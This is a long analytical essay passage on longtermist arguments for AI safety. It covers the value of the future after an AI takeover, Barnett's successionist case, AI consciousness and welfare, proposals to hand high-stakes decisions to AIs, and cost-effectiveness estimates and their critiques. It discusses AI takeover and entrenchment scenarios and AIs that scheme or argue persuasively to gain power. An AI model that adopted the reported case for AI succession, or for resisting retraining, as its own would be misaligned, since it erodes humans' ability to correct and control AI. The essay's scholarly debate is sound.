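Even if safety research prevents an AI catastrophe, it may not add to the number of good lives in the future. Greaves and MacAskill think the chance that humanity would evolve again if an asteroid killed everyone is minuscule. But a superintelligent AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and it might settle space itself and fill it with other minds.

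The loss from an AI takeover is therefore the difference between two futures. If V is the value of the future under human control, and an AI civilisation would be worth a fraction f of that, a takeover loses

(1 − f) × V

If f is 0, the takeover is as bad as the asteroid. If f is 1, nothing is lost except the lives of people killed at the time, and if f is negative, the takeover is worse than extinction. On the total view, even a hundredth of V is vast, but AI's rank among existential risks depends more closely on f. Suppose Ord's 1 in 10 is the chance that misaligned AI takes over for good. AI then ranks above engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30, only if f is below two-thirds, and above nuclear war, at 1 in 1,000, as long as f is below 0.99.

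### Four outcomes

If humans die out or permanently lose control of their future, they could leave behind any of four worlds. The table shows the value of each world, judged by its effect on future beings, first for someone who thinks only experience matters and then for someone who thinks what matters is whether beings get what they want.

| What remains | If experience matters | If satisfied preferences matter |
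|---|---|---|
| No minds at all | Everything lost | Everything lost |
| AI without experience | Everything lost | Depends on whether the AIs' preferences count, and whether they get what they want |
| AI with experience and poor lives | Most value lost; worse than extinction if the lives are worse than no life | Most value lost, or worse |
| AI with good lives | Little or nothing lost, perhaps a gain | Little or nothing lost, perhaps a gain |

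All four are catastrophes for the people a takeover kills, and for anyone who values humanity for its own sake. Whether the last is an *existential* catastrophe depends on the definition. Bostrom's is not limited to our species, so a flourishing AI civilisation might not qualify. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) uses Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and the last of its six claims is that a total loss of human power would meet it. Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent. Someone who thought a permanent loss of human power was 10 per cent likely, and had a 50 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe if it happened, would put the existential risk at 5 per cent.

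### Persistent states and lock-in

Greaves and MacAskill treat most AI disasters as a choice between lasting futures that all contain many minds. They represent each exact condition the world could be in at one moment as a point in a space, and history as a path through that space. A persistent state is a region where the world, once it enters, is expected to stay for an extremely long time. People can affect the far future if the world may soon settle into one of several persistent states that differ greatly in value, and if something people do now changes the odds. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, and humanity's continued existence is another, though less secure.

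Some longtermists describe two ways AI could establish lasting rule. In a takeover, an AI permanently suppresses or eliminates humans. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian country builds superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world, with an AI police force and army that make rebellion impossible. Before the country's leader dies, he hands control to an AI that shares his goals, which it could learn from his speech and behaviour or copy from a scan of his brain. Either kind of rule could last as long as civilisation does, because software can replicate itself and does not age.

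The population need not be small under either. A ruler with almost any large ambition would have reason to settle the stars and create an enormous workforce. The workers might be mostly AIs, but Greaves and MacAskill count as "human" any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Suppose a trillion beings will live whatever happens, at an average welfare of 80 in one future and 20 in the other. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worse future to the better one adds

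0.01 × 10¹² × (80 − 20) = 600 billion

units of expected welfare without adding a single life. The argument for safety work is then about how good the future will be, and a larger AI population makes it stronger.

However, Greaves and MacAskill count only catastrophes at least as bad as extinction when they estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. Someone who expects an AI civilisation to go fairly well would have to assign such a catastrophe a lower probability.

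Lock-in happens when a feature of the world, such as a ruler's ideology or the ownership of distant galaxies, becomes stable for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* compares this with several rival views of the long run. Competition might drive intelligent life to spread through the stars and evolve towards maximal reproductive fitness. Moral reflection might reliably lead it to a higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures. Or the choices of intelligent beings might remain so uncertain that nobody could ever predict the next thousand years. If any of these views is right, it matters much less who controls the first superintelligence. The persistent-state argument requires that civilisation can become stable in many different forms, for millions or trillions of years, and that early events help determine which form it takes.

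### The case for accepting AI successors

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports growing support for the idea that AI should succeed humanity. Some "successionists" oppose tormenting humans but accept that digital species may replace them. A more extreme case was Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI.

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) reaches a milder conclusion on purely utilitarian grounds. Total utilitarians do not care which species has the welfare. Alignment work makes what AIs want match what humans want, but unaligned AIs in control of the universe would presumably get what they want too. Alignment is therefore roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, unless aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings.

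Barnett finds little reason to expect either. Octopuses and humans are widely thought to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness may arise fairly easily in complex minds. Most scientific theories of consciousness also explain it in terms of information processing that machines could also do. An AI may get satisfaction from achieving a goal that looks pointless, much as a person may from owning a luxury watch they wanted.

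Few humans are total utilitarians. People mostly create other conscious beings to use them, as when they breed animals for meat. They also want to keep nature wild, which would rule out building data centres full of happy digital minds on protected land. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on their own consumption. The number of conscious AIs would then depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, and the answer would be similar in a world with unaligned AI. A small, rich human population might even produce less total welfare than a vast population of AIs who each consumed less.

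Barnett thinks longtermists who apply Bostrom's argument from *Astronomical Waste* to AI have confused existential risk with the risk that another form of life will replace humanity. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. He would give unaligned AIs legal rights and some control over the future, just as people give these to children who may not share their parents' values.

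Barnett still supports alignment work because it would protect people alive now, but he is much less sympathetic to delaying AI. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* distinguishes total utilitarians from people who care mainly about the present generation and from "human species preservationists", who care most that the species continues. The preservationists would accept a century's delay in curing ageing to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett guesses that delay does the present generation more harm than good if the risk of extinction is below about one in three. He draws on a model by the economist Chad Jones in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If extra wealth loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk is much lower, unless AI also lengthens people's lives.

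### Whether AIs would have experiences

Barnett's evidence from evolution is less useful if something can be intelligent without being conscious. One commenter on his post traced the usual doubt on this point to Yudkowsky's view of intelligence as optimisation. In that view, humans aim at joy, curiosity and friendship, but these are not part of what makes humans good at achieving their aims. The octopus shows that animals evolved consciousness more than once, but a machine built to reach goals could still lack it.

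Being conscious would not guarantee AIs good lives either. The same commenter, who broadly agreed with Barnett, expected AIs to spend far more time producing things than consuming them. Pain may be too crude to motivate a clever mind, but fear and stress could be useful, and an AI civilisation might contain a great deal of both. Barnett compares AI goals with a shopper's desire for a watch, but the lives of AIs might be more like those of the factory workers who make it. An aligned civilisation could also make the mistake of creating AIs that live this way, but some people in it would presumably object.

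These doubts could raise or lower f. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the AIs have no experiences, a 30 per cent chance that their lives are as good as those in a human future, and a 20 per cent chance that their lives are as bad as those human lives would be good. Then f is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.1, and a takeover would lose nine-tenths as much value as extinction would. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the real ones. Barnett could reply that AIs might be more conscious than humans, in which case f could exceed 1.

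### What AIs would want

Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, he distinguished a moral patient, whose own suffering or welfare matters, from a morally desirable successor, which would do good things with the universe. An AI could suffer terribly and still want to build a worthless future, or it might have no experiences and yet create a wonderful future for others.

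Many people feel they should be happy for AI descendants, whatever those descendants choose to do. Christiano thought this feeling came from comparing AIs with children. In a passage Barnett quotes, he said it would be equally accurate to compare them with corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise profit. Barnett replies that developers train AIs largely on human writing, so even an unaligned AI would probably have absorbed many human ideas about what is valuable. He grants that an AI can understand those ideas without caring about them.

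A critic commenting on his post argued that almost all the value in an advanced civilisation would come from people deliberately trying to create it. Computers used to run extremely good lives could hold far more welfare than the same computers doing ordinary economic work. If so, the important question is who would put resources into creating that value, and how much they would put in.

Another commenter, Rohin, offered a toy model. Suppose a million sets of values are compatible with humanity's general moral concepts, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including Rohin's own. An aligned AI gives each of those 1,000 equal weight, so Rohin's values get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI has some number S of sets, drawn at random from the million. The chance that Rohin's are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/S. Their expected weight is therefore

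S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

whatever S is. By Rohin's standards the aligned future looks a thousand times better, and a utilitarian can run the same calculation for utilitarianism.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that an unaligned AI's values would be a random draw, which Barnett rejects. If training on human writing made an unaligned AI a hundred times more likely to share a given human value, the advantage of alignment would fall from a thousandfold to tenfold. He also pointed out that future generations of humans will have different values, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Rohin answered that future humans will share much more of his background than an AI would. That seems right, but a difference of degree cannot justify treating every change in human values as harmless and every AI's values as worthless.

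Christiano himself preferred aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, because alignment leaves people time to think before they do anything irreversible. His plan B was a good successor, perhaps a simulated civilisation that people had tested for its willingness to cooperate. Barnett objected that keeping options open for humans favours human values from the start. Another participant noted that the options are worth keeping only if one expects humanity to use them reasonably. Even so, humans who keep control can later hand it to AIs they judge worthy, but they cannot take it back once they have lost it. A utilitarian who is unsure about f therefore has a reason to wait, provided that waiting would not lose a great deal of value.

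### Loyalty to humanity

A different reply rejects Barnett's impartial standpoint. Many people care about their families, languages and traditions, and about the human species, regardless of how much welfare these produce. They can regard replacement by happy machines as a terrible loss and still think the machines' happiness matters. Barnett calls the preference for the human species a form of discrimination, like other prejudices based on group membership. But parents who save their own child before a stranger's are not obviously prejudiced, and loyalty to humanity may be more like that.

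Longtermists who favor humanity by excluding AIs from the beings who matter can no longer count vast populations of digital minds in the value of the future, and the largest estimates of that value depend on such minds. They could count digital minds that humans choose to create and exclude those that an unaligned AI creates, but the welfare would be the same in both cases. It is more consistent to count both and treat loyalty to humanity as a separate reason to prefer a human future, though the strength of that reason does not obviously grow with the number of galaxies settled.

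People don't need this kind of loyalty to object to a takeover that kills billions. Barnett thinks those deaths would not be much worse than the deaths from ageing that people already face, but most people would see a moral difference between failing to cure ageing and building something that kills everyone.

### Surviving and flourishing

If AI successors can be good or bad, so can human ones, and preventing catastrophe is only part of improving the future. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, writes the expected value of the future as

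S × F

where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill puts S above 80 per cent and F below 10 per cent. Taking exactly those figures, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent of the best. Removing all risk would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points and 36 times as much. In general the ratio is S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S).

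| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 50% | 90% | About 0.11 |

The first three rows are MacAskill's. The last row shows that the result reverses for someone who thinks survival is unlikely but that survivors will do well. The two gains are equal whenever S and F are equal.

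An F of 10 per cent is a stronger claim than it may seem. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define value by gambles. If an even chance of the best future or near-term extinction would be better than having a given future for certain, that future is worth less than half of the best. A future worth 10 per cent is only as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of near-term extinction. They admit that it is not intuitively obvious that so many futures that seem wonderful fall this far short, and they add that one might think such a gamble is better than the certain future and still think it wrong to take.

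They reach their low figure partly by treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If ten factors each reach 80 per cent of their ideal level, the product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A society might be free and rich but treat digital workers as property, or give distant galaxies to whoever reaches them first. It might fill space with blissful minds that have no knowledge or friendship, which would be a great waste unless pleasure is all that matters. Someone who thinks a free and happy society is already close to the best possible would set F much higher, and most of the argument would no longer apply.

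MacAskill's main doubt is about tractability. The figure of 36 compares complete solutions to both problems, which nobody can achieve. If a year's work removed 1 per cent of the risk but closed only a thirty-sixth of 1 per cent of the gap in flourishing, the two results would be equally valuable. He therefore claims only that the problems are in the same range of priority. He adds, in favour of flourishing, that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely to be badly run, so the future saved may be worse than average.

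He also assumes that a future under AI takeover would have roughly no value, which Barnett disputes. If takeover made up all of the 20 per cent risk, and the AI's future were half as good as the default human one, preventing takeover would gain 1 point instead of 2. Perfect flourishing would then be 72 times as valuable as preventing takeover, instead of 36. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AIs could run a near-best society if they came to hold the right moral views and acted on them.

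### AI character, AI welfare and concentrated power

MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection, rather than choosing a utopia now. One step towards viatopia is to prevent any small group from using AGI to seize power. Alignment alone does not help prevent this, since an AI that does exactly what its user intends would be ideal for the dictator in Greaves and MacAskill's entrenchment scenario.

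Protecting AI welfare can also conflict with safety. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad argue that developers must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Confining a system or retraining it until it obeys may reduce the first danger but increase the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that altering an AI enough might amount to killing it, and that owning a being with moral status might be wrong even if it enjoys its work. But giving digital minds full voting rights would also be risky, because they can multiply quickly and would soon outvote everyone else.

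Work on AI character concerns the values and dispositions that developers give their systems. MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), written during a visit to Forethought. He argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could become wiser and more virtuous than humans and could act fast enough to manage rapid technological change. He guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and that the likely human-run world would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world.

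Under the proposal, people should have strong evidence before any handover that the AIs are not secretly scheming, reason well about philosophy, and have coherent preferences but will change their values for good reasons. The AIs should also have shown good judgment in smaller tasks, such as running a company. To limit the loss of human power, Bentham's Bulldog suggests humans could keep the resources of nearby space while AIs used distant regions to create as much value as possible.

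Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. Professional philosophers could judge an AI's arguments, but good arguments are weak evidence of good motives, since an AI that wanted power would also have a reason to produce them. A record of running companies well would not show how an AI would behave once nobody could remove it. Bentham's Bulldog expects a full handover to require giving AIs control of the legal system. People who later discovered a mistake would then need the AIs' consent to correct it.

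## Tiny probabilities, large stakes and lasting effects

The last of the five premises is that work done now can lower the risk from AI. Nobody knows by how much, and longtermists have often replied that a minute reduction would be enough. Bostrom gave the best-known calculation in his 2013 paper on existential risk. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth

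10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

This is a hundred million lives, assuming no settlements in space and no digital minds. The calculation leaves open what such a reduction would cost and whether humanity would last a billion years after surviving the present danger.

### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill estimate how much spending on AI safety would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. They admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence, so they begin with expert estimates of the risk from AI, which tend to range from 1 to 10 per cent. To be cautious, they use 0.1 per cent for the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. Multiplying the two figures gives a reduction of one in 100,000 for $1 billion, or one in a trillion for $100.

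The value of that reduction depends on how many people they expect to live in the future. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, but they also try 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, based on ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries on Earth. The table shows how many lives, or their equivalent in value, each $100 would save.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
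|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, AI safety is the only one of the three long-term causes that beats malaria nets, and it does so by a factor of 4,000. It also has the weakest evidence of the three. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they hit the Earth, but the two figures for AI are judgments.

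The figure those judgments produce, 0.001 per cent, is older than the reasoning now given for it. Masrani, a critic of longtermism, quotes an earlier version of the paper in which Greaves and MacAskill simply assumed that $1 billion would lower the risk from AI by that amount. On that assumption, and with 10¹⁵ lives to come, a gift of $10,000 was worth 100,000 lives. In the 2021 working paper, which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, the same 0.001 per cent is the product of two estimates. The figure may still be reasonable, but it looks like a round guess that was justified afterwards.

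Greaves and MacAskill respond to this kind of doubt by asking how low the figures would have to be for malaria nets to be a better use of money. If only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the risk from AI is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion would remove only 0.001 per cent of that risk, then $100 spent on reducing it would save 0.001 lives, and malaria nets would be better. They think it would be unreasonable to accept all three assumptions together, though they concede that this is contentious.

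Arel, in a prize-winning essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how far such estimates can stretch. In the pessimistic version, 100,000 people work on existential risk for 10,000 years, at 1,000 hours a year each, and raise the chance of lasting safety by one percentage point. Arel also allows a 99 per cent chance that nothing people do now affects the long-term future, perhaps because we live in a simulation. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the result is

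10¹⁶ × 0.01 × 0.01 ÷ 10¹² hours = 1 life per hour

or about one life per $100. Moderate assumptions, which allow for digital minds and travel between stars, give 10³⁶ lives per dollar, and optimistic ones give 10⁷². Even the lowest figure is forty times better than malaria nets. But the value of a dollar differs by a factor of 10⁷⁴ between the lowest estimate and the highest, so almost everything depends on assumptions about physics and the nature of minds, and almost nothing on what safety researchers do.

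### "Eight lives per dollar"

In the closing talk at the Singularity Institute's 2009 Singularity Summit, Institute researcher Anna Salamon estimated that work on AI risk saves about 800 lives for every $100, or for every half-day of someone's time. This is the calculation that critics remember best, and it probably did not count future people. Critics later shortened it to "8 lives per dollar" and treated it as a claim about donations to the Institute. Her defenders replied that she was estimating the value of work on AI risk in general.

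The New Atlantis (2009), whose reporter found the talk underwhelming, recorded two of her inputs, a 7 per cent risk from AI and about 7 billion lives. Almost seven billion people were alive in 2009, so she seems to have left out future generations. If so, eight lives per dollar means that each dollar lowers the risk of extinction by about one in a billion. Using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives instead, the same reduction would have been worth more than eleven million lives per dollar.

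Salamon did have future people in mind. Her talk at the same summit, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, put the stakes at 6.7 billion lives plus "all potential progeny". But her famous figure of eight lives per dollar is high because she thought money could do so much to reduce the risk, and it does not depend on the size of the future. A 7 per cent chance of losing seven billion people is 490 million expected deaths. At eight lives per dollar, with no diminishing returns, $61 million would have removed the danger altogether.

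She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it relied on many simplifications and estimated figures, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes seemed high. She argued more broadly that people choose careers and causes out of habit when they could write down estimates and compare them. But she also said the bargain seemed robust, and that the figure might fall by a factor of ten if AI developed more gradually. Some years later she withdrew that, saying that the question now seemed more complicated, that her estimate was lower though still high, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

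Estimates for ordinary charities had also been too optimistic. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of effective altruism, claimed in 2009 that $200 could save a life. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for malaria nets is twenty times as high. Researchers found the error by studying what the charities achieved, but nobody can yet check efforts to prevent extinction in this way.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

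In 2007 Yudkowsky described a problem for anyone who chooses by expected value. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to kill an unimaginable number of people. The story is almost certainly false, but suppose the victim gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the stranger threatens 10³⁰ people. Refusing then leads to ten billion deaths in expectation. If the victim lowers the probability, the stranger can name a vastly bigger number with only a few more words. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. He meant it as a puzzle about rational choice and did not recommend paying.

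Philosophers call a rule for making choices "fanatical" if, for any certain good and any probability above zero, some payoff is large enough to make a gamble with that probability better than the certain good. Maximising expected value is fanatical unless there is a ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be.

One obvious remedy, ignoring any probability below some threshold such as one in a million, can fail when many people follow it. Suppose ten million people each have an independent one-in-two-million chance of saving a city if they act. If they all follow the rule, nobody acts, and together they give up a better than 99 per cent chance of saving the city.

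Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, another Oxford philosopher, found a deeper difficulty. Suppose someone can exchange a guaranteed good for a gamble on one a thousand times as large, then keep exchanging each gamble for another that is 1 per cent less likely to succeed but offers a thousand times as much. Each exchange looks like a clear improvement, yet after 1,375 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in a million. Avoiding this result means refusing one of the exchanges or denying that a series of improvements leads to something better. Fanaticism is therefore hard to avoid as well as hard to accept, so rejecting it is not an easy way to refute longtermism.

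Many longtermists reply that the probabilities in their own argument are not tiny. The Global Priorities Institute's summary discusses the objection using Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. People act on much smaller probabilities when they wear seat belts in case of a fatal crash on a single journey. The probability of the catastrophe itself is higher still, and Ord estimates it at 1 in 10 and Yudkowsky at above 50 per cent.

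The probability is much smaller for an individual: on the same figures, someone who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference. Similarly, one vote almost never decides a national election, but it can still be worth casting because the result affects millions of people. A small donation is likewise part of a joint effort whose overall chance of success is not tiny. However, we know that votes are counted and that the candidate with enough of them wins, whereas we don't know that a billion dollars of safety research prevents 1 per cent of catastrophes. This lack of support for the estimate is a much more serious problem for the longtermist case than the smallness of the probability.

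### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky had made the problem of unsupported estimates precise on GiveWell's blog in 2011. He treated an estimate of how much good a donation does as one piece of evidence, to be combined with what one already knew about donations in general. Suppose we measure value so that a typical donation scores 0 and most fall within a point or so of it; more exactly, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a particular donation scores X, and the estimate has a standard error of e. What we should then expect is

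X ÷ (1 + e²)

If the estimate is 10 and the error is 1, the adjusted value is 5. Rough calculations about the far future are much less reliable than this, and their errors tend to grow with the estimates. When the error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. Beyond a certain point, a larger estimate should therefore raise our expectations less.

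In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, in which he declined to recommend it to donors. He did not accept that enormous stakes could make up for weak reasons to think the Institute's work would help.

The weakness of his method is that it assumes a bell curve, which makes a donation ten standard deviations better than average practically impossible, so no rough estimate could persuade us that we had found one. If the best opportunities are rare but far better than the rest, as many people think they are in charity and scientific research, the adjustment should be milder. Commenters on Salamon's figure disagreed about this. One held that we should start by considering eight lives per dollar very unlikely and demand a lot of evidence for it. Another replied that a little effort has a disproportionate effect in many possible worlds, and that such worlds do not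 look especially improbable from the outside.

The adjustment depends on the error in the estimate as well as the size of the future. Better evidence about the danger, or about which research helps, reduces that error and brings the adjusted value closer to the original estimate. Donors therefore have a reason to want such evidence before they trust the arithmetic, and GiveWell then tried to collect roughly this kind of evidence.

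### If the danger never ends

Thorstad has an objection that applies even if the risk is high and people can clearly reduce it. He published it in 2023, and it concerns what happens afterwards. Suppose each century of human civilisation is worth v, and each brings the same probability r of an existential catastrophe, which costs us that century and all later ones. The expected value of the future is then

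v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20 per cent, this comes to 4v, so the entire future is worth only four safe centuries. If every century carries the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this one, the future is worth five.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Those who survive it have had this century, worth v, and face the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Together these come to v ÷ r, so the gain is

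f × r × v ÷ r = f × v

The gain from reducing this century's risk does not depend on r. A higher r means there is more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects balance exactly. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent gains a tenth of a century, and removing it completely gains one century.

This changes the earlier sums enormously. With ten billion lives in each century and a constant risk of 20 per cent, surviving the present century is worth 50 billion lives. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ then saves 500 lives instead of a hundred million, and Greaves and MacAskill's $100 saves 0.05, only twice as many as the same sum spent on malaria nets. AI safety might still be an excellent cause. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent, as Ord thinks, and $1 billion really does remove 1 per cent of that risk, $100 saves five lives. But that result depends on a high present risk and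 a few centuries of future people, and someone could also use it to argue for AI safety without relying on longtermism.

One reply is that later centuries will be worth more than ours because the population will grow. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent on that assumption, if the risk in every later century stays at 20 per cent.

| Value of the nth century | Gain from the cut |
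|---|---|
| v (no growth) | 0.1v |
| n × v | 0.5v |
| n² × v | 4.5v |
| n³ × v | 60.5v |

The last row is generous about space settlement. Nothing travels faster than light, so in the long run the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Sixty centuries is a large gain from a modest cut in risk, but it is far less than the millions of centuries in Bostrom's calculation, because a civilisation that faces a one-in-five risk of destruction every century will seldom last long enough to settle much of the galaxy.

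### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for the period when a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned how to avoid doing so. In this debate, it refers to the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

Suppose the risk is r this century and q in every later one. Surviving this century is now worth v ÷ q, so reducing its risk by a fraction f gains

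f × r × v ÷ q

With r at 20 per cent, f at 10 per cent and q at 0.01 per cent, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × v ÷ 0.0001 = 200v, compared with 0.1v when the risk stayed constant. The same work is 2,000 times as valuable because of what people assume about the centuries after their own.

The risk has to fall a long way, and soon. The next table again uses a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, and varies how many centuries, including this one, the risk stays at 20 per cent.

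| Length of the dangerous period | Gain if risk then falls to 1% a century | Gain if risk then falls to 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 200v |
| 5 centuries | 0.88v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.36v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.13v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity is so unlikely to reach the safe period that we gain almost nothing from it. If the risk falls only to 1 per cent a century, the gain is at most two centuries' worth.

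Even the most cautious longtermist estimates depend on something like this drop. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted figure assumes that humanity will last for 10,000 centuries in expectation, which requires a risk of about 0.01 per cent a century if the risk is constant. The average risk would have to be below about 0.0002 per cent a century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years.

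But a longtermist doesn't have to be sure of the hypothesis. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to the version in which the danger ends after this century and q is 0.01 per cent still expects a gain of about 20v. Someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance expects about 2v. This is a good reply to anyone who treats Thorstad's result as proof that reducing risk has little value. It also brings back the earlier worry, because as confidence in the hypothesis falls, more of the value comes from a future the person doesn't expect.

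Risk could fall because richer societies can spend more on safety and people may learn from near misses. Colonies on other planets would also make humanity safer, but a hostile AI might follow and destroy them, and they may take longer to build than the timescale in the table. New technology has been the main source of new dangers so far, and nothing guarantees that it will stop creating them in a century or two. Thorstad doubts that any of the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall can support a fall as steep and as early as the argument needs.

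### Whether a benevolent AGI would end it

Many longtermists think AI itself could end the time of perils. A benevolent AGI could design vaccines within hours, detect secret weapons programmes and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Yudkowsky imagined such a guardian in 2001. Much of the danger from AI may also come from a single transition. If the first superintelligent systems turn out well and help people control later ones, humanity may not face the same risk again each century, in which case Thorstad's constant r would be the wrong model for that risk.

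The possibility changes which work is most valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk this century is 20 per cent. If humanity survives, there is a 10 per cent chance that a benevolent AGI has brought the risk down to 0.01 per cent a century for good. Otherwise it stays at 20 per cent. Surviving this century is then worth

0.1 × 10,000v + 0.9 × 5v = about 1,005v

Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent gains about 20v, while raising the chance that survivors get their guardian by one percentage point gains about 80v. On these figures, alignment research is better than most other ways of preventing extinction because it might both reduce this century's risk and make a guardian more likely. Better defences against asteroids or viruses would only help humanity survive into the next dangerous century.

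The 0.01 per cent figure is hard to justify because a civilisation facing that risk each century would last a million years on average, and the guardian would have to stay both benevolent and effective for about that long. Greaves and MacAskill's oldest example of an enduring charitable foundation is King's School, Canterbury, which dates from 597. An AI could preserve its goals better than a school can, but it would need enough power over everyone else to prevent new dangers, and a mistake in its goals would last as long as the protection.

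A world with several AGIs of roughly equal power might avoid that mistake, but its safety would depend on their keeping the peace with one another. Aligning the first systems would not guarantee that peace, because an AGI that faithfully serves one government does nothing to stop another government from building a weapon, and it might build one itself. Benevolent AGI is therefore a plausible way out of the time of perils, but only if it comes with institutions, or a concentration of power, that nobody has yet shown to be both safe and stable. Resting the longtermist case on it requires a more specific prediction than the claim that AI is dangerous.

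### How long an effect lasts

Surviving this century is one way to change the future. Any other lasting change faces a similar problem, since later events may undo it. Tarsney, a philosopher who was then at the Global Priorities Institute, modelled this fading of influence. Suppose an action has a small probability p of moving the world into a better condition, which is worth w more each year than the alternative. In any given year there is a chance s that something else wipes out the difference. A later catastrophe may destroy the world that the action saved, or other people may bring about the same improvement without it. In the simplest case, the expected benefit is

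p × w ÷ s

If s, the yearly chance of interference, is 1 per cent, the difference lasts for an average of 100 years, compared with a million years if s is one in a million. When civilisation spreads through space, w grows with roughly the cube of time, and the benefit becomes proportional to 1 ÷ s⁴. Halving s then makes the action sixteen times as valuable.

Nobody knows s, and the average over different guesses behaves oddly. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that s is 1 per cent and leaves a 0.1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. The expected duration is

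0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = about 1,100 years

About 1,000 of those years come from the possibility that the person considers a thousand times less likely. Tarsney concluded that for someone who simply maximises expected value, the case for longtermism holds up quite well even though our influence fades over time. But on some reasonable views of the world, the case depends entirely on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and a person who refuses to act on those may do better to help people now.

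Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the view that the expected effects of our actions fade quickly enough for near-term effects to dominate. They accept it for some decisions but reject it for those that influence which persistent state the world will enter. Their strongest example of such a state is extinction. Laws, research programmes and companies' safety policies are much easier to undo than extinction. A safety technique invented in 2026 might matter enormously if it prevents an AI takeover in 2030, but if other researchers would have found it by 2028 anyway, its long-term value is close to zero.

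### Cluelessness

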